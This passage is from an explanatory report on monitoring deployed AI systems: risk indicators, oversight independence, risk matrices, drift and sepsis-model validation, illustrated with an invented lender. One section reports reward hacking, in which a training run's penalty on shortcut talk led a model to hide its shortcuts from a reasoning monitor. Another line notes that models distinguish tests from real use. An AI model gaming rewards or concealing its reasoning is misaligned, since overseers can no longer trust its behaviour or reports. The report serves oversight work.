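# Monitoring AI systems in use: risk metrics and independent oversight

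## What it means to monitor an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system means repeatedly measuring the system and its effects after people have begun to use it. It covers the whole deployed system, which is an AI system in at least partial real use, together with the software, data and people around the model. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice to DevOps and MLOps. DevOps, which was taking hold by 2008, builds automated checks into each stage of software development, and MLOps later applied the same habit to machine-learning models. Those checks find crashes and slow responses, but an AI system can pass all of them while its answers get worse.

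The worked examples use one invented lender. Its scoring model screens 10,000 loan applications a month, and its chat assistant holds 200,000 conversations a month with customers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The lender is both provider and deployer of the scoring model, which it built itself, but only the deployer of the assistant, which it bought from an AI company.

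The split matters because each party has different information. In medicine, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track the product's stability while adopting organisations check whether clinical work and users stay safe. Similarly, in the lender's case, the AI company knows when it has altered the assistant, and the lender knows whether a customer got the right repayment date.

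### Why tests before release are not enough

Suppose the lender's staff hold 3,000 trial conversations with the assistant and find no serious error. An assistant that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 conversations, on average, would still complete 3,000 without one about one time in twenty (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.0497). At 200,000 conversations a month, it would make about 200 serious errors a month. This calculation also assumes that trial conversations resemble real ones, which makes the trial look more reliable than it is.

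Tests done before release often fail to predict how well an AI system will work in use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to read medical scenarios, say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot running on one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people without a chatbot. This was partly because people left out information the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted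 the failures well. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but even a smaller gap would show that tests without real users can miss failures.

A language model can also respond differently to the same input on different runs, so one pass through a test set only samples its behaviour. Small differences in wording add to this variation. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

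The product can also change, sometimes without the deployer knowing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the company's account of three changes it made in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, its programming assistant. It lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. It introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It also added a limit on the length of answers to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's requests. All three changes were in the software around the model. Users complained, but at first neither the company's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the length limit, and the company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the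 investigation. By April, a business that had tested Claude Code only in February would have been relying on results for an earlier version of the product.

The conditions in which an AI system operates also change. Upstart, an American lending marketplace, is the closest real case to the invented lender. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's model tightened credit in the third quarter of 2025 in response to signs of economic stress. The company's conversion rate, which reflects the number of loans approved, fell from 23.9% to 20.6% even as applications reached a three-year high. For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, that drop would mean 330 fewer loans a month. Upstart's chief executive conceded that the model was "overreacting", and its chief technology officer attributed the swing partly to real volatility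 in the economy and partly to the model's design. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that investors have since filed at least two suits over the company's risk algorithms.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which an output is judged. Upstart could see its conversion rate move within a quarter, but it could not tell as quickly whether the extra refusals were mistakes. The ground truth for a loan is whether the borrower repays, which takes months or years to learn and is never known for an applicant who doesn't get a loan.

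The most capable general-purpose models present a further problem, because tests before release do not reliably predict their usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls this finding the "evaluation gap". It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested.

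Early testing is still useful, and some monitoring work has to happen before release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. If the lender does not store the model's version number with each decision, it cannot later work out which version refused which applicant. The lender should also keep its original predictions of what might go wrong, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after deployment as partly a comparison of real outcomes with those earlier analyses.

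### From a metric to an audit

A metric is a quantity computed by a fixed rule, such as the share of applications the lender approves each week. Most metrics call for no action. A risk indicator is a metric that an organisation chooses because a change in it signals that a named harm is becoming more likely or has occurred. The lender might choose the share of conversations in which the assistant misstates an interest rate, because these errors can lead people to borrow on terms they have misunderstood.

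A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a specified person must take a specified action. A limit marked on a dashboard is not a threshold if nobody is assigned to act on it. The lender could set a threshold of 0.1%, or 200 conversations a month, and write down that the head of customer service must replace the assistant's answers about rates with fixed text when the indicator reaches it.

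An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. If a lender's assistant gives a customer the wrong payment date and the customer is charged a late fee, that is an incident. If an employee notices the wrong date and calls the customer in time to prevent the fee, that is a near miss.

An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. That finding depends heavily on the criteria. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica judged the tool by its false alarms and found it unfair to Black defendants. The developer used a different definition of fairness and found that it passed, so an auditor with no agreed criterion could have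 sided with either.

People usually think of audits as occasional and monitoring as continuous. Vadlamani and colleagues want audits to run continuously too, estimating the risk that a system in use is violating its limits on fairness or safety. These audits would still differ from monitoring, because an audit ends in a verdict on whether the system meets a standard, while monitoring can produce numbers for years without anyone reaching a verdict.

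### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST report, NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the fullest attempt to categorize what there is to monitor. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, partly by asking three language models to sort the abstracts. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and a final one with 157 people. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into categories, revising the draft categories as they went, and the literature review grew to 87 papers.

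The result is a map of what practitioners talk about. NIST's staff worked from notes and invited many of the participants, so the report gives no measure of how common any problem is, and Rao and colleagues present it mainly as a record of difficulties, among them cost, staffing, dependence on suppliers and privacy. The six categories leave each organisation to choose its own metrics. The lender might choose these:

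| Kind of monitoring | What it is meant to establish | Example metric for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Actual defaults among approved borrowers, divided by the number the scoring model predicted |
| Operations | Whether the service stays steady across its infrastructure | Share of chat messages that receive a reply within five seconds |
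| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results from it | Share of the scoring model's recommendations that loan officers overrule |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | Share of staged attacks that extract another customer's data from the assistant |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and internal rules | Share of refusal letters that give the reasons the lender's own rules call for |
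| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects on people are good | Approval rate in each district, compared with the same month a year earlier |

Some of these metrics are easy to misread. An overrule rate close to zero could mean that the model is excellent, or that loan officers have stopped checking its decisions. A zero success rate for staged attacks may only mean that the attackers tried too narrow a range of attacks.

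The categories also overlap, as the NIST team acknowledges. If the lender's model starts refusing older applicants more often than their repayment record warrants, the problem belongs under functionality, probably under compliance, and under large-scale impacts if enough people are affected. Vadlamani and colleagues, who apply the six categories to audits, put fairness requirements under compliance and discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts. A sensible lender would measure the gap once and send the figure to everyone who needs it.

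Of the six, operations and compliance took up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Security made up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop statements.

### Monitoring and oversight

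Workshop participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and who can act on anything that is found. The second question raises a distinction that organisations easily lose. Monitoring produces measurements, and the people responsible for oversight judge them and can compel action.

If monitoring shows that the lender's approvals in one district have fallen by a third since the spring, somebody still has to decide whether the fall has a good explanation and, if it doesn't, order the data team to change the model or switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about much larger dangers, which may remain after they are detected if nobody who hears of them has the authority to intervene. The paper allows for an exception, which is that fixed limits on what a system may do can prevent some harm without anyone detecting anything. For example, an assistant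 without permission to alter loans cannot do so, however badly a conversation goes.

Teams that run AI systems do much of the oversight themselves. Oversight is independent when the people doing it did not build the system, do not answer to those who did, and can report unwelcome findings. Most checkers are partly independent, so it helps to ask five separate questions about any of them.

1. Who appoints and pays the checker? A firm that the lender hires, and may decline to hire again, has a reason to be gentle. Appointment by the board instead of the data team weakens that reason without removing it.
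2. What can the checker see? Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.
3. May the checker publish? Removing customers' personal details from a report is reasonable. If the lender can also remove the conclusion, the finding may go no further than the people it embarrasses.
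4. Can the checker stop the system? Where it cannot, much depends on who receives its findings and how soon that person has to respond.
5. Did the checker help to build what it checks? Builders tend to test for the failures they thought of while building. At Anthropic, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal changes had also made it harder for staff to reproduce what customers were seeing.

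Good answers to all five questions rarely occur together. Vadlamani and colleagues describe who typically audits AI systems and what access they have: internal teams can see everything, trusted outside auditors see part, and researchers, civil society groups and users see only inputs and outputs. Access tends to shrink with distance from the builder, with the main exception being public authorities, which can inspect as far as the law allows. A university researcher who sends the lender's assistant a thousand test questions doesn't answer to anyone at the lender and can publish the results, but can't find out why the assistant went wrong. The lender's own data team could find out within a day if it received the researcher's results and someone had the authority to make it look.

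## Deciding what to measure

An organisation can choose indicators only for the AI systems it knows it has, so it starts by listing them. The list should record what each system does, who supplies it, which version is running, what data it uses and which decisions depend on it. The lender would begin with the scoring model and the chat assistant, then probably find others, such as a fraud filter inside its payment software and a note-taker that joins video calls. Suppliers often add AI features to products a company already owns, so the company may be running systems that nobody there decided to adopt.

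Tools that staff adopt unofficially are the hardest to list. A loan officer who pastes applicants' bank statements into a public chatbot to get a summary has made that chatbot part of the lending process, and has probably sent personal data outside the company. Organisations will find some of these tools in expense claims and network logs, and more by asking staff, provided managers promise not to punish honest answers. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) found that more organisations monitored their live systems than had tools for keeping an inventory, so some may be watching one system closely without knowing what else they run.

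The next step is to rank the systems by how many people a failure would affect, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The lender's scoring model comes first, because a wrongful refusal can deprive someone of a home. The note-taker comes near the bottom, unless it also records calls with customers who are in debt. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued for giving priority to risks that could affect vulnerable people or large groups, however hard those risks are to measure.

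For each system near the top, the lender then writes down specific ways it could hurt someone. A data team can test for "The model refuses applicants over 60 who would have repaid, because it treats retirement as a loss of income", since it identifies the people, the harm and a possible cause, while "bias" is too vague to measure. The list should include uses the lender never intended, such as a fraudster coaxing another customer's details out of the assistant. Most organisations do not list misuse systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Staff who answer complaints should help engineers write the list, because they know about failures that never reach the data team. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that leaving such people out of the design of measures produces misleading evaluations.

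Each harm needs two indicators. An early-warning indicator moves before most of the damage occurs, but it can raise false alarms. An after-the-fact indicator counts the damage itself, so it is harder to dispute and arrives later. Each indicator also needs a data source, a frequency and an owner, who should be one named person with access to the data. For three of the lender's harms, the result might look like this:

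| Harm | Indicator | Kind | Data source | Owner | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers receive loans they cannot repay | Share of new borrowers who miss their first payment | Early warning | Payment records | Head of credit risk | Weekly |
| Borrowers receive loans they cannot repay | Defaults within 12 months, divided by the number the model predicted | After the fact | Payment records and stored predictions | Head of credit risk | Monthly |
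| The model refuses older applicants who would have repaid | Approval rate for applicants over 60, divided by the rate for the age group with the highest rate | Early warning | Application records | Head of compliance | Monthly |
| The model refuses older applicants who would have repaid | Number of refusals of applicants over 60 that loan officers reverse on appeal | After the fact | Appeal files | Head of compliance | Monthly |
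| The assistant gives wrong payment dates and customers pay late fees | Share of conversations in which the date given differs from the account record | Early warning | Chat logs matched to account records | Head of customer service | Daily |
| The assistant gives wrong payment dates and customers pay late fees | Late fees refunded because of the assistant's errors | After the fact | Refund records | Head of customer service | Monthly |

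All six indicators have weaknesses that the owner should write down beside them. A borrower who misses the first payment is already in trouble, so the missed-payment indicator gives early warning only for the people who would have received the next loans. A low approval rate for older applicants may reflect a real difference in repayment. The appeals figure leaves out everyone who was refused and did not appeal, which is probably most of those refused.

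### Scoring risks with a matrix

The lender's full list may run to thirty harms, too many to monitor closely. Many organisations shorten such a list with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In a common version, staff score each harm from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiply the scores, so the worst possible result is 25. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) noted that organisations were using matrices to assess risks ranging from highway construction to terrorism, and that national and international standards had encouraged their use, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

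The trouble with multiplying the scores is that they are ordinal, which means that they give an order and nothing more. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it need not be twice as bad. Suppose the lender gives a likelihood of 5 to anything that happens more than 100 times a year and a 2 to anything that happens once in one to ten years. It gives a severity of 1 to losses under $100 per event and a 5 to losses over $100,000. Three invented harms then compare as follows:

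| Harm | Frequency | Loss per event | Matrix score | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a wrong payment date | 1,800 a year | $40 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $72,000 |
| A fault in the scoring model misprices a batch of loans | Once in 5 years | $200,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | $40,000 |
| The assistant leaks customers' financial records | Once in 5 years | $20 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | $4 million |

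The matrix ranks the mispriced loans above the wrong dates, although the wrong dates cost nearly twice as much. It also gives the mispriced loans and the leak the same score because both losses fall in the top band, although the leak costs a hundred times as much.

The ranking even depends on how the lender numbers its levels. With levels 1 to 5, a harm with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1 scores 5, and ranks below a harm with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2, which scores 6. If the lender numbers the same levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, the first harm scores 16 and the second scores 8, so the ranking reverses even though neither harm has changed.

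Colouring the cells red, amber and green avoids the multiplication but has a related problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's result that a matrix agrees with the underlying numbers only if its design follows certain rules. One rule is that every harm in a red cell must have a larger average loss (likelihood times loss) than every harm in a green cell. The lowest likelihood column starts at zero, so every cell in it, even the one for the most severe harms, covers some harms with an average loss close to zero. Some harms in the green cells have a larger average loss than that, so the rule forbids red anywhere in the column. A lender that follows the rule cannot put a very rare catastrophe in its top category, while a lender that breaks it will sometimes put a negligible risk there. Cox also found that matrices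 can do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is roughly the pattern in the lender's table.

The alternative is to estimate frequencies and losses directly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using ranges of values, probability distributions and ratio scales, on which 10 is twice 5 and multiplication makes sense. The lender might estimate that it will misprice a batch of loans once every 2 to 20 years, at a cost of $50,000 to $1 million each time. The average loss would then be between $2,500 and $500,000 a year. Because that range is so wide, the lender should find out more about the fault before ranking it.

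The numbers for rare harms are guesses, but so is a likelihood score of 2, and the range at least shows how uncertain the guess is. A more serious objection is that money is a poor measure of some harms. A $40 fee may be trivial to one customer and a week's food to another, and being refused a loan because of your age has no obvious price. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described ranking events by their probability multiplied by how undesirable the people affected would find them. This includes harms that have no price, but the multiplication still needs a scale on which twice the number means twice as bad. The lender could instead report the number of people harmed alongside the monetary estimate and leave the final comparison to human judgement.

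Matrices are quick to use and help people with different jobs talk about the same risks. The lender could reasonably use one to sort thirty harms into rough groups, then estimate the ten or so that look most serious, along with any rare catastrophes that ranked low in the matrix.

### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave open

The AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the inventory and deciding who is responsible for what. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes map as the function in which an organisation specifies why it is developing a system, what the system requires, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. Measure covers choosing and tracking indicators, and manage covers deciding which risks to treat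 first.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks and to decide what to monitor, how and when. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

Neither document makes those decisions for the lender. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the ISO standard does not specify technical methods for judging performance after release, and that NIST's recommendations are high-level. One lender could compare approval rates by age every week while another read its complaints once a year, and both could say they were following the framework. This freedom is partly sensible, because a hospital and a lender need different indicators.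 It also reflects how little there is to prescribe, as Rao and colleagues describe validated monitoring methods as still nascent.

The ISO standard also fits the lender's scoring model better than it fits the assistant. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the standard mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. The lender can state the purpose of its scoring model in a sentence, but customers can ask the assistant about anything, so no list of its uses will be complete.

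### How a good indicator goes bad

Wallach said at the workshop that people usually measure what is easy to measure instead of what is most important. This is called the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave an example from New York City, which requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. She said that when campaigners asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

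The lender faces the same temptation to measure what is easy. Its software already records how fast the assistant replies, so it can chart response times at no extra cost. To find out whether customers understood their loan terms, it would have to telephone some of them. Weidinger suggested user testing, surveys and interviews for harms of this kind, and Wallach argued that some information about a potentially serious risk is far better than none. Twenty calls a month would give the lender only a rough figure, but they could reveal a misunderstanding that response times would not show.

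A good indicator can also get worse because people act on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Suppose the lender ties the head of customer service's bonus to a fall in refunded late fees. Fixing the assistant would reduce refunds, but so would a longer refund form. Even an honest manager might add the form to prevent fraud, see refunds fall and conclude that the assistant had improved.

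Training can have the same effect on an AI model. Developers reward models for high scores, which a model can sometimes earn through a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can catch a shortcut if the model discusses it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

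Searching that run's reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fair evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them. The size of the effect could well differ in a larger model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

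The lender should keep at least one measure of each serious harm out of both bonuses and training. For example, each month it could randomly pick 50 customers who asked the assistant for a payment date and check whether they paid a late fee they didn't owe. If refunds fall but this figure doesn't, the refund form is the likely cause.

### How many organisations monitor their systems

The most widely circulated figure is that 48% of organisations monitor their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. It comes from a Gradient Flow survey sponsored by Pacific AI, which sells AI governance software. The survey collected 351 responses between February and May 2025 through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, so the sample was not random. Of the respondents, 91% worked for organisations with operations in the United States. The main analysis covered the 316 respondents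 whose organisations were at least assessing generative AI. Only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into production, so some of those that reported no monitoring may have had little to monitor.

The figure for small companies is even less reliable. Gradient Flow gives it as 9% in its key findings and 29% in its closing section, without explaining the difference. TRENDS Research repeats only the 9%. Dataversity reversed the main finding, reporting that 48% of organisations do not monitor their systems.

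Evidence from American hospitals is stronger, though it concerns predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of returning to hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys by the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, for ASTP, the US government's health technology office. ASTP reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. According to Healthcare Dive's account of the brief, 82% of the users had checked accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored the tools after introducing them. The 71% and 79% figures together imply that about 56% of all the hospitals used predictive AI and evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. MedTech Dive describes a separate study of the 2023 survey, in which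 1,696 hospitals, about 65% of those surveyed, used predictive models and 61% of the users had evaluated them.

Even the 79% is hard to interpret, because a hospital could have answered yes whether it reviewed its model once after installing it or checked it every week.

For lenders, the closest survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75% of the 118 firms surveyed were using AI, and that nearly half of the firms using it only partly understood it. A firm that only partly understands its AI systems will struggle to write down how they could cause harm. The two regulators have since opened a voluntary 2026 edition of the survey, with results expected by the end of the year, according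 to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

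## Measuring whether a predictive model still works, and for whom

Chang and colleagues found that, among American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, 20% did so for only some or a few, and 18% said they did not know. Proper monitoring means comparing a model's predictions with what later happened. There are several ways to do this, and each can give a good result for a model that is failing.

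### Four measures and what they miss

The best-known failure of a predictive model in hospitals supplies real numbers. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 adults treated at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They had 38,455 hospital stays between them, and sepsis occurred in 2,552. With an alert for any score of 6 or more, the results were:

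| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model flags. Here it was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, so the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases. It was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model classified 80% of all stays correctly, but because sepsis is uncommon, a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

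Unlike sensitivity and precision, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the score at which the hospital sets its alert. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who are flagged, at every possible alert level. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

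Calibration is how closely estimated risks match actual frequencies. If the lender's model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 50 of them should default. The Michigan researchers also found that the sepsis model was poorly calibrated.

| Measure | What it compares | How a bad model can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Real cases flagged, out of all real cases | It flags everybody |
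| Precision | Real cases flagged, out of everyone flagged | It flags one obvious case and ignores the rest |
| AUC | Scores of real cases against scores of everyone else | It ranks people correctly but doubles everyone's risk |
| Calibration | Estimated risks against actual frequencies | It gives everybody the average risk |

Precision can also change when the model hasn't. If the Epic model kept the same sensitivity and flagged the same share of healthy patients, but only 2% of patients had sepsis instead of 7%, its precision would fall from 12% to about 4%.

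The most important measure depends on how the organisation uses the prediction. A lender that sets interest rates from the estimated risk of default needs good calibration, because halving every risk estimate would make it underprice every loan without changing the model's AUC. A lender that only uses the estimates to refuse the riskiest applicants cares more about ranking, and about sensitivity and precision at its cutoff score.

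### The Epic model since 2021

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came mostly from how each defined sepsis and dated its onset. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), the researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model built that way partly learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. Singh thought the definition was the wrong one for patients, though he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. An alert could have been most useful for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but in the Michigan data the model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

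Later studies of the original model mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of them (total cohort 922,754) and found an AUC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer.

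Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, while the original model ran silently in the background. The new version performed better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With alert levels set to catch 60% of cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

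The Michigan figure of 0.63 is therefore a poor guide to the current product. It still matters because Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were using the original version, compared with 95 on the new one. With the new version, hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Epic advises against using its scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then.

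With the same software, the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level, it would have missed far more patients than it expected. A lender that opens in a new region should expect a similar difference and check its model there separately.

### Drift

Input drift, a change in the cases that reach the model, does not always make its predictions worse. If the lender starts advertising to students, more of its applicants will be young people with short credit histories. The model's predictions for them may still be accurate if its training data included enough people like them.

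The relation between inputs and outcomes can also drift. After a sharp rise in rents, an applicant with a given income and debts is more likely to default than the same person would have been two years earlier. The application form looks identical, so the model gives the same score. Researchers call this concept drift, and they call a change in the inputs covariate shift. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

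Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody changed the models or their alert levels in that time. Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the model's estimates are too extreme, with high risks estimated too high and low risks too low.

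| System | Measure | Before release | First six months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts transfer to intensive care | AUC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Predicts sepsis | AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Predicts bad outcomes from scans | AUC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

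A team that tracked only AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong with the first two systems for six months. In the system that used scans, the AUC fell further but the calibration slope worsened less, so a team that tracked only calibration would have underestimated the problem.

Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that can be detected without knowing outcomes. Calibration got worse as more inputs were missing and, in three of the four systems, as data arrived later. Changes in patients' age and other characteristics had little to do with it. In the two systems used in acute care, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for one of the systems took two to eight weeks. The evidence comes from four anonymous systems in one organisation, and something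 else might have caused both the missing data and the worse calibration. But counting missing inputs takes so little effort that the lender should do it anyway, starting with the data it buys from credit bureaus.

Other evidence of this kind is scarce. *From model failure to system harm* describes a model, used across the US Veterans Health Administration, whose precision fell over time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI after development, found few studies with strong evidence from live monitoring, with radiology and wealthy countries overrepresented.

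### The population stability index

Credit analysts often summarise input drift with the population stability index. They sort the scores from a baseline period into bands and record the share in each, e. Later they record the new share in each band, a. The index is the sum of (a − e) ln(a/e) over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender's baseline had 20% of applicants in each of five bands, and this month's shares run from 10% to 30%:

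| Score band | Baseline share (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. They would therefore investigate the lender's value of 0.135.

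These cut-offs are conventions, and they ignore the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, random variation produces an average index of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new cases (assuming a large baseline). For a branch with 60 applications and ten bands, that is 9/60, or 0.15, which looks like a moderate shift. For 10,000 applications and five bands, it is 0.0004, so a value of 0.05 would be a real change, even though analysts customarily ignore it.

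The index can't show that accuracy has fallen, because its formula doesn't include outcomes. In the example, more applicants now have high scores. The model is still working if these applicants really are safer borrowers, but not if they have learned to overstate their incomes, and the index is 0.135 in both cases. It would also be 0.135 if the shares ran in the opposite direction, from 30% in the lowest band to 10% in the highest. If the risk of default doubled at every score but the share of applicants in each band stayed the same, the index would be zero.

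### When the truth arrives late

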